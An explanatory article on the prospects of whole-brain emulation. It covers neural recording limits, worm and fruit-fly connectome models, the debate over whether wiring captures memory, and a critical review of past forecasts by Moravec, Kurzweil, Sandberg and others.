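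Zebrafish larvae avoid much of this problem because they are transparent and their brains are only about 0.2 millimetres thick. Even so, Wang and colleagues' microscope covered about 85% of the brain's volume. Scattering and the shadow of the eyes hid the rest.

Implants could get closer to deep neurons, but they need power and give off heat. In *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*, Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues (2013) estimated that a cell-sized sensor would have to use less than 10 nanowatts to avoid damaging nearby cells. At that limit, one sensor for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would add up to 860 watts, while the brain itself runs on 20 watts. To add only one watt in total, each sensor would have to use about a thousandth of the limit. Dean and colleagues thought getting the data out might be even harder, because existing radio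 and optical links don't scale to billions of sensors.

Electrodes take up space. The shank of a Neuropixels probe, the electrode that neuroscientists use most, measures 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section. If it picks up neurons up to 0.1 millimetres away, covering all the tissue would take a grid of shanks about 0.14 millimetres apart. Inserting them would displace 7% of the brain, or 84 cubic centimetres in a human, and cut many blood vessels. Halving both dimensions of each shank would cut the displaced volume to a quarter. Some researchers are fairly optimistic about this route. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis in which advanced electrodes might someday record from most neurons in the cortex, or from a large fraction of a rodent or primate brain.

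A more speculative method would have each neuron record its activity in DNA, which researchers would read after death. This would require neither light nor wires, but the enzymes that copy DNA work at irregular speeds, so it would be hard to tell exactly when a neuron fired.

Movement disrupts recording at every scale. Schons reports that the best worm recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width each second. Wang and colleagues held their fish in gel, but blood flowing through the brain still cast moving stripes over the images, and in one fish they had to discard about 40% of the neurons they had identified.

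Holding an animal still also changes what its brain does. Urai and colleagues describe experiments in which signals related to movement, including small fidgets, were much larger than those related to the animal's task. A recording from a restrained animal may therefore be a poor guide to how its brain works in ordinary life.

### Recording fewer neurons

The multiplier is based on recording every neuron at once, but researchers could record different groups in turn. At a million neurons per session, a human brain would take 86,000 sessions, and ten microscopes running one-hour sessions without a break would finish in about a year. This would remove most of the gap in data rate, but the microscopes still couldn't reach the deep neurons.

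Recording neurons in separate sessions also loses information about how they vary together. When an animal's attention drifts, for example, thousands of neurons may change their firing together. According to Urai and colleagues, those changes looked like random noise in recordings of one neuron at a time. A model fit to separate recordings could also treat them as noise.

Some experiments suggest that a small part of the brain's activity is enough to predict behaviour. In one experiment, a program that used only the strongest shared pattern of activity in a monkey's visual cortex predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as a program that used the whole dataset. This is encouraging for simulation, which only has to match outputs, but it helps emulation much less because many different sets of neurons could produce the same shared pattern.

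Even a complete recording might leave many of a model's parameters undetermined. In one mouse experiment, only about 18% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to striped patterns. Another experiment used a wider range of images, and up to 70% responded. A neuron that stays silent throughout a recording reveals very little about its synapses, so researchers need long recordings in varied conditions. But most whole-brain recordings last minutes to hours.

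### Predicting function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of the recording in large brains. Researchers would record small animals as completely as possible while stimulating chosen neurons, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. A program would learn from these data how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour. Researchers could then scan a mouse or human brain, use the program to set the parameters of each neuron model, and check the result against whatever recordings they could get.

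The idea is plausible because a neuron's shape, ion channels and synapses produce its electrical behaviour, so a scan that captures the right details should contain most of the necessary information. The hard part is finding out which details those are and how to read them.

There is some evidence that wiring can explain what a circuit does. Researchers had already used recordings to identify neurons that track a fruit fly's heading. In the connectome, researchers then found a precise offset in the connections between two types of cell, and used it to work out how the fly converts directions relative to its body into directions relative to its surroundings. In larval zebrafish, models that use the connectome have predicted the activity of a circuit that controls eye movements. The fruit-fly feeding model is another partial success.

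These circuits are small and their functions are fairly well understood, so success with them doesn't show that a program could set the numbers for every neuron in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

Progress has been slow partly because matched data are rare. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench, which recorded and scanned the same fish's brain, has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Its electron microscope images show few molecules, and Schons warns that a good model might need labels for hundreds of them. A program trained on fish data may also fail on human neurons, which include types that fish lack.

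How much the proposal would shrink the multiplier depends on which animals researchers have to record. The table is based on 200 samples a second and compares each target with Schons's figure for today's best rate and with the rate Wang and colleagues achieved.

| What researchers record | Neurons | Samples per second | Multiplier from 2 × 10⁷ | Multiplier from 3.8 × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish brain | 78,000 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 0.8 | 4 |
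| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 92,000 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 0.9 | 5 |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 1.4 | 7 |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 700 | 3,700 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 860,000 | 4.5 million |

The last column is the better guide for small animals, because Wang and colleagues sampled 200 times a second. If zebrafish are enough, recording has to improve only about fourfold, which would take around five years at the pace Zanichelli and colleagues measured. If the program has to learn from a whole mouse brain, recording has to improve 700-fold to 3,700-fold, which would take 24 to 30 years at the same pace, assuming that someone also solves the problem of depth. Recording many separate cubic millimetres of mouse brain might be a workable compromise, at least near the surface.

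Part of the burden would move to scanning, because the scan of the human brain would have to show molecules as well as wiring.

Nobody yet knows which animals and labels would be enough. Schons thinks a series of increasingly large studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could help answer this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists such feasibility studies among projects that cost $100 million or more.

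## Can a multiplier measure what is not yet understood?

The multipliers for computing, scanning and recording compare quantities that people can count. To calculate a multiplier for neuron models, researchers would have to know what a good enough model contains, and they don't. If nobody knows how a synapse changes after a day of learning, a faster computer won't correct the model's rule for that change.

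Critics of emulation therefore argue that it depends on future discoveries, which don't double every few years. The best way to test this argument is to look at an animal so small that computing and scanning stopped being obstacles long ago.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The 1986 connectome covered about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow directly from one neuron to another. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would produce 60,000 samples a second, about a sixtieth of what the best fish recording achieves. By these figures, all three multipliers are below one, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm.

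The longest-running attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it senses. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals.

BAAIWorm, probably the most advanced model so far, does include the senses. It appeared in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The virtual worm detects a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the movement changes what it detects next. The worm moves towards the chemical in a realistic zigzag.

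Each neuron in BAAIWorm has compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. But the team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the model neurons' activity roughly matched those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had tuned the model to reproduce such recordings.

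BAAIWorm also includes only 136 neurons, 45% of the worm's total, and it cannot learn. Real worms also reverse, sleep, search for food and learn to avoid harmful smells. Like every other worm model Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, BAAIWorm omits neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons release to influence other cells, often at a distance. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

That omission is probably serious. Randi and colleagues switched on single neurons with light and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

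Other models cover different parts of the problem. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, which uses the complete connectome and reproduces crawling, avoidance and turns. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movement from its neural activity. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model assumes that neurons are independent of one another given the worm's behaviour. This assumption may be good enough for predicting movement, but it can't explain how the neurons produce it.

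One study comes close to giving a multiplier for the missing knowledge. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms that could then predict the worms' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the error fell steadily with more data. On that trend, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, or 30 times as many. But these networks only have to match the recordings, so even a perfect one would still be a simulation, and researchers might learn nothing from it about which synapses or chemicals produced the activity.

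### Is the worm a fair test?

Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record because of the way they move. He puts coverage in crawling worms at less than a third, but the 2025 report he led describes a better result. Atanas and colleagues followed about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 moving worms, but each session lasted 16 minutes and sampled the neurons only 1.7 times a second.

That is about 255 samples a second in total, so the multiplier for a moving worm is about 235, not a sixtieth. The multiplier may be lower, because most worm neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage and may not need 200 samples a second. Schons is right that a recording method that works well in one animal can fail in another, even one with far fewer neurons.

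But movement doesn't explain why most of the worm's neurons still lack electrical measurements, since researchers dissect the worm and hold it still before attaching a fine electrode to a neuron. The method is slow because it handles only one or a few cells at a time. Movement also doesn't explain why the models omit neuropeptides.

A third explanation is that nobody has made a full attempt. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and the existing measurements come from many laboratories using different methods. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm converts its inputs into outputs, and they expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

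The worm therefore supports the critics on an important point, since a connectome and ample computing did not produce an emulation in forty years. But the missing facts may just be unmeasured, and some look measurable with today's methods.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit-fly model from UC Berkeley shows how far wiring alone can go. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. When a neuron fires, it changes the input g of each neuron it connects to by

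Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it, which software predicts from the microscope images. With the model's other settings, signals have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The team tuned only one number, the strength of 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that signals from the fly's sugar sensors would reach a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it also depends on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the motor neuron in only one of 100 runs, compared with every run on the real connectome.

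The team then tested the model on 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. They activated each type in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four made the fly extend its proboscis.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* presents the 95% as the model's accuracy at predicting motor behaviour in general, a much broader claim. Only 14 types extended the proboscis in real flies, so a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found ten of the 14 with only one false alarm.

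To study grooming, Shiu and colleagues stimulated touch-sensitive neurons in the model. The activity spread to a small group of neurons that earlier experiments had linked to cleaning the antennae.

The model's mistakes are also informative. All its neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate some of them. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another neuron that normally suppresses this response. In the model that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. The model also wrongly predicts that a type called Usnea is unnecessary for feeding. The connectome shows Usnea's synapses but not its neuropeptides, which seem to matter for feeding. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, real flies behaved as if those cells had been switched off.

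### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed. Its co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

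The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain came from Shiu and colleagues' published model, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the linking software turned events such as touching food into signals for the sensory neurons, then read a few output neurons that controlled turning, forward speed and the proboscis.

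*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. Without it, the brain model could send the body commands to turn or speed up, but other software had to work out the leg movements.

Realistic movement is poor evidence for an emulation. The Transmitter reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded to Eon by connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. The body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs, because a trained program translated the worm's neural activity into leg movements.

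Many of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 have a similar weakness. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the fly, which appears to play a video game, had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw. In his view, a complete loop from sensing to movement in an intact connectome is an unsolved research problem.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, an October 2026 preprint. They used a map that includes the nerve cord and kept Shiu's settings unchanged. Before running the model, they wrote down what 15 known pathways should do. Seven passed, four failed and four gave partial or conditional results. One of the last four worked only after the team added an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't show.

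They then put the model in a virtual body and counted how many of 32 smell sources it could reach around obstacles.

| Virtual fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 |
| Same number of connections per neuron, shuffled partners | 5.8 |
| Mushroom body (the centre for learning smells) removed | 3.5 |
| Random walk | 2.2 |
| Program that heads straight for the nearest source | 29 to 32 |

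The fly with shuffled wiring did much worse than the fly with the real wiring, so the details of the wiring matter. But the neurons did little of the navigation. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the left and right and calculated the turn, while the body software produced the steps. The brain mainly contributed one number for how attractive the smell was. In a simpler arena, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body and set that number by hand, and the fly reached every source again. The pathway tests are therefore better evidence for the model than the navigation is.

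### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons. According to Mineault, it doesn't give a synapse's exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Synapse counts give a rough estimate of strength, which can be badly wrong.

In a real fly, a smell activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that help store memories of smells. In Minnick and colleagues' model, it activated 68%, and the cells kept firing after the smell was gone. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the typical share down to about 7%. The team could correct this because other researchers had measured Kenyon cells in living flies. For most parts of a human brain, nobody would have such a measurement to show that the model was wrong.

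Chemical signalling is harder to add. A single peptide or neuromodulator can affect many neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues say sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals. A scan with the right labels might show which cells make and detect each signal, but researchers would still have to learn how the signal changes a cell's behaviour.

The biggest gap is in the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Such a rule has roughly the form

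Δw = F(w, a, b, c)

where w is the synapse's strength, a and b are the recent activity of the two neurons, and c is the chemical state in and around the synapse. For most synapses, researchers don't know the function F, which chemicals belong in c, or how far back the activity matters. There is no point in counting how many values they need to measure until they know what the values are.

When biologists know a learning rule fairly well, adding it to a model can work. When a fly meets a smell together with something harmful, dopamine weakens certain synapses from the Kenyon cells, and the fly learns to avoid the smell. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their model. All 20 virtual flies reached the smell before training, and none did afterwards.

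However, simulated flies that received the punishment signal without the smell also learned to avoid the smell, because their Kenyon cells were firing all the time. The flies needed the smell and the signal together only after the team corrected the synapse strengths. A correct learning rule can therefore give the wrong result if the rest of the model is inaccurate. The team also supplied the punishment signal from outside, whereas in a real fly it comes from the brain's own dopamine neurons.

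Small errors in a learning rule can also build up. If a rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% every hour and nothing corrected it, after a month the synapse would be about twice as strong as it should be. Real neurons have ways of limiting such drift, but a model has to reproduce those accurately too.

To work out a rule, researchers have to see the same synapse before and after a known pattern of activity. The microscopes that map whole brains need dead tissue, so they can image each synapse only once. Microscopes for living brains can image the same synapse repeatedly over days, but they reach only a small share of the synapses and miss most of the molecules. The molecules probably matter, since sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories by acting on the brain's chemistry.

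Zanichelli and colleagues count full plasticity, including the growth and loss of synapses, among the minimum requirements for an emulation. None of the worm or fly models discussed here meets this requirement.

### Miller, Jones and Hanson

The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller made the sceptics' case in the New York Times in 2015, and the biologist PZ Myers quotes him at length in *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*. Miller argued that a connectome might give the average strength of each synapse, but that the real strength changes with every signal and, more permanently, with learning. He compared using one fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between airports. Each synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and he suspected that some of this machinery controls how easily the synapse can change, which may protect old memories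 from new ones.

Miller also thought mapping a whole brain was very far off, because the best map at the time covered only 1,700 synapses. Ten years later, researchers had mapped a block of mouse cortex with 523 million synapses, about 300,000 times as many, although software had found most of them and people had checked only a small part. That half of Miller's argument is now much weaker, but his point about learning is nearly as strong as it was in 2015.

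The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Miller that the ratio between the brain's complexity and the pace of progress is what matters, which is essentially the reasoning behind a multiplier. Myers answered with the example of the genome. Reading DNA has become much cheaper, but biologists still can't work out in detail how a genome produces a cell, and they won't learn this by reading more DNA.

The physicist Richard Jones, whom Robin Hanson quotes in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, goes further than Miller. Jones argues that computer chips have scale separation only because engineers designed it in. He sees no reason to expect it in the brain, which nobody designed. He also holds that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in biology, and that the brain's activity keeps rebuilding its physical structure.

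Hanson replies that evolution also produces separate parts with separate jobs, such as lungs and muscles. A brain processes signals, and to do so reliably it must protect them from most other activity in its cells. An emulation would then need to copy only how each cell turns input signals and its internal state into outputs. Jones says biological computation is random, but Hanson points out randomness is easy to imitate. As evidence that copying signals works, he cites the 200,000 people who had artificial ears when he wrote.

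Artificial ears are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. An implant sends signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret them even if they differ from those of a natural ear. No one has replaced a part of the brain that stores memories and shown that the memories survived.

Jones's argument also has a gap, because a model can reproduce behavior that molecules produce without tracking each molecule. Ion channels are molecules, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations predict a neuron's spikes from a few averages without following any single channel. Similarly, a dynamic synapse model with a handful of variables can already reproduce many of the short-term changes Miller describes.

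Miller establishes that a simulated brain with fixed synapses can't be a full emulation. Hanson gives a good reason to expect that a model can ignore most molecular detail, but he doesn't give a way to find out which details. If a protein affects how a synapse will respond tomorrow, it is part of the cell's internal state, and Hanson's emulation has to include its effect. He accepts that brain scans will probably need substantial chemical detail. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many variables a model needs for each synapse, which experiments can determine.

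### An experiment that could decide

A good first test would use the fruit fly's memory for smells. Researchers could teach flies to avoid one of two smells, check what each fly had learned, and then preserve its brain and scan it with labels for many proteins. They would kill some flies an hour after training and others several days later. A second team, not told what each fly had learned, would build several models of each brain. The simplest would use only the wiring and the size of each synapse, and the others would add more and more molecular detail. The team would then test which of the two smells each model avoids.

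A model that guessed would choose correctly half the time. If the simplest models chose correctly about as often as the real flies, Hanson's view would hold for this kind of memory. If only the models with molecular detail succeeded, Miller and Jones would be right that wiring isn't enough, and the comparison would show which molecules mattered. If every model failed, the scans might lack something important or the neuron models might be wrong, and researchers would have to find out which.

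Reading an old memory doesn't test whether a model can form new ones. To test this, the researchers could scan some flies after the first lesson and teach the rest to avoid the other smell instead. Models of the scanned flies would receive the same second lesson and have to predict how quickly the living flies changed their preference and how their synapses changed over the following days. Because scanning kills the fly, no one could compare a model with the later life of the same animal. A fair standard would be that the models differ from the living flies no more than those flies differ from one another.

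The mushroom body contains about 4,600 of the relevant cells. Recent fly work cost $214 per neuron, and at that rate mapping them would cost about $1 million per fly, or $50 million for 50 flies, excluding the protein labels. Mapping a worm would cost far less, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that its tough skin often keeps labels out.

Researchers would still have to repeat the test in mice. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring varies little between flies and accounts for much of what its brain does, while a mammal's cortex depends more on learning. But the answer could at least be stated as a number of extra variables per synapse, each of which would add 1.7 petabytes to a human emulation. Ten would add 17 petabytes, and 1,000 would add 1,700.

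## What dates have forecasts given, and how have they fared?

Forecasts of when human brain emulation, or computers powerful enough for it, would arrive range from 2019 to the early 22nd century. The earliest dates came from extrapolating the price of computing. Some of these forecasts predicted computer speeds surprisingly well, but no emulation followed when computers reached those speeds. Later forecasts also estimate when scanning and neuroscience will be advanced enough, which takes much more guesswork.

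### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a robot vision program would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, analysed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that a great player could apply a thirtieth of their brainpower to chess. This is weak support for his estimate, because he had no separate way of measuring that fraction.

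According to Moravec, computer performance doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of that speed in 1998, and he expected them to exceed it within a decade.

He was right about supercomputers. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the fastest machine of November 2006 ran at nearly three times the speed he said was needed. He was also roughly right about cheap computers. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. It cost about $1,600, or slightly less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

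Moravec's forecast for memory did much worse. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and noted that memory and speed had always grown together. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less than he allowed.

None of this brought emulation closer, because Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to match human abilities. His figure works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

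Ray Kurzweil's better-known date of 2045 is when he expects machine computation to transform human society, an event he calls the Singularity. It is also not a date for emulation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument in his 2005 book. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world was already spending more than $100 billion a year on computing. At that price, $100 billion would buy 10²⁵ calculations per second, enough for about 500 million brains by his 1999 estimate.

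The early 2030s now look far too soon. At the RTX 4090's price, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so reaching 10¹⁷ would take a 2,000-fold gain. Price-performance would have to double every six or seven months between 2026 and 2032, but for graphics chips it doubled every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

Kurzweil also gave a date for modeling the brain, and that date has passed. The website for his book, *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the resolution of brain scanning as roughly doubling each year and calls it conservative to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s. As of 2026, the most detailed model of a mouse cortex can't learn, and most of the wiring in the largest human model is invented. A yearly doubling would have improved scanning a millionfold in twenty years, but the number of neurons researchers can record has doubled only every 1.6 to 7.4 years, depending on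 the method and the data.

In his recent sequel, Kurzweil keeps 2045 as his main date and expects people to extend their minds millions-fold by then, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*. Writers on emulation often borrow the year. A neuroscientist's 2025 article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, gives 2045 as the most optimistic forecast for mind uploading and the end of the century as another.

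### The roadmap's dates

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy the FLOP/s needed to emulate a brain at each level of detail. For ordinary computers, they assumed that price-performance grows tenfold every 6.4 years, or 49,000-fold in thirty years. For supercomputers, they assumed tenfold growth every 3.7 years, or 130-millionfold in thirty.

| Level | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
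|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column corrects an apparent error in the published supercomputer dates, which are right only if $1 million already bought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. The supercomputer Roadrunner ran at that speed, but it cost about $100 million by the roadmap's own estimate. The well-known dates of 2019 for a spiking network and 2033 for electrophysiology therefore seem to apply to a budget of $100 million. With $1 million, the same growth rate gives 2026 and 2041.

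Even the corrected dates are much too early. At the supercomputer rate, $1 million should buy about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2026, but it buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ in H100 chips, or 340 times less.

The forecast for ordinary computers, however, was almost exactly right. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, $1 million in 2007 dollars buys 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026. Adjusting for inflation changes the comparison by less than a factor of two. Some of this accuracy is luck, because progress was faster than their trend in some years and slower in others.

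For a project with $1 billion, the roadmap subtracts 19 years from its dates for ordinary computers, which gives 2023 for a spiking network and 2049 for electrophysiology. The 2023 forecast also came true. That year, $1 billion of H100s could do the arithmetic for a spiking network in real time, though they could not supply the 8,000 terabytes of memory the roadmap calls for.

If computing keeps improving at its 2015 to 2022 pace, the forecast dates still ahead will prove too early. H100s costing $1 million are 450 times too slow to emulate a human brain as a spiking network. Closing that gap takes 8.8 doublings, which at that pace would last until about 2059 instead of the forecast 2042.

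A spiking network the size of the human cortex may soon run on a large supercomputer. Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman pe supercomputerul european* reports that researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that such a network can scale to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER, a European machine that performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 5,000 connections per neuron, far more than in the Fudan simulation. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex points out in the same article that a network can match the brain's size without simulating the brain.

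Sandberg and Bostrom offered their dates as the earliest at which the hardware would be affordable. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model at the level of electrophysiology is detailed enough, and they expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. In 2008 they also saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, but eighteen years later nobody has emulated even a worm. That delay should count against their dates for human emulation, although simply adding it to them would be arbitrary.

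### A millionfold gain in thirty years

In 2015 the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith predicted that artificial agents would match people's intelligence and physical abilities by around 2065. He assumed that the number of neurons a computer can simulate in real time doubles every 18 months, which is about a millionfold increase in thirty years.

Price-performance has grown much more slowly than this since he wrote. His rate would have produced a 160-fold gain between 2015 and 2026, while the rate measured for graphics chips from 2015 to 2022 would produce about an eightfold gain over the same eleven years.

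Specialised brain simulations have come closer. The fastest run of the cortex benchmark listed for 2018 took 2.5 seconds to simulate one second, and the fastest in 2026 took 0.044. That is a 57-fold gain in eight years, compared with 40-fold at Eliasmith's predicted rate. But much of the gain came from adapting programs to their hardware for the first time, and the comparison doesn't account for the cost of the machines. Eliasmith also expected neuromorphic chips to take over because ordinary digital ones would need too much power, but the fastest run in 2026 used a digital chip built for AI.

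He also said that the number of neurons recorded grows exponentially, but the study he cited, by Stevenson and Kording, implies only a 17-fold gain in thirty years.

Eliasmith's forecast could come true without an emulation, because an agent that behaves like a person doesn't have to copy anyone's brain. His model, Spaun, performs eight tasks with simulated neurons whose connections come from a theory of how the brain works, not from a scan.

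### Sandberg's random scenarios

Each of these forecasts uses a single growth rate and a fixed requirement. Sandberg's 2014 model instead treats each uncertain quantity as random. His program, a Monte Carlo simulation, generated 100,000 possible futures and counted how many had produced an emulation by each year.

For each scenario, the program draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, with a spread of one level, which determines the FLOP/s required. It then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

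Next, the program fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of computing per dollar. The curve rises quickly for a while, then slows and levels off. Sandberg used Koh and Magee's historical data and resampled them for each scenario, so that some data points appear several times and others not at all. The hardware arrives in the year when the budget first buys enough computing, or never if the curve levels off too low.

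The program also picks a random year within the next thirty for large-scale research on scanning to begin. Scanning succeeds after a delay drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative delays made positive. The neuroscience needed to interpret the scan arrives after a separate delay from the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

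The emulation arrives when all three are ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose the program draws a requirement of 10²² FLOP/s and a budget of $100 million. Computing must then reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per dollar, which the curve might reach in 2060. If research starts in 2030, and scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience 25, scanning is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055. Hardware is ready last, so the emulation arrives in 2060 and the scenario counts as limited by hardware.

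Emulation before 2040 is unlikely because the arrival date is the latest of three dates, one each for computing, scanning and neuroscience. Arriving that early requires cheap computing, quick scanning and quick neuroscience together, which happens in 2.4% of the successful scenarios.

### How the computing curve changes the date

Sandberg ran the model with three versions of the computing curve. The main version uses Koh and Magee's data, and the appendices use Nordhaus's data and a pure exponential, which never levels off.

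| | Koh and Magee | Nordhaus | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successes by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half of successes by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters of successes by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Successes before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Almost none |
| Computing never suffices | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
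| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |

Success is much less likely with the Nordhaus data, even though the median date is five years earlier. In just over half the scenarios, computing levels off before it is cheap enough. The median covers only the scenarios that succeed, which tend to be those with modest requirements.

If we draw a straight line between the quartiles, about 32% of successes in the main version come by 2056, thirty years from 2026. Since only 80% of scenarios succeed, the overall chance of an emulation by then is about 25%. It is about 21% with the Nordhaus data and close to zero with the pure exponential.

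These percentages are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. Sandberg says to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and describes the model as little more than a way of combining his own guesses.

The computing curve is an especially large source of uncertainty. In the main version, the 90% range for computing per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS. The data end before any clear levelling off, so small changes in which points the program draws can greatly change the curve's ceiling. The top of the range is physically impossible. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, even for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom. To reach the top of the range, one dollar would have to buy trillions of kilograms of computers running at that limit.

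The median curve also gives a very optimistic long-run forecast of 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS per dollar in 2100. To get there from the H100, price-performance would have to double about every 15 months for 74 years, which would take it far beyond the limits of conventional chips.

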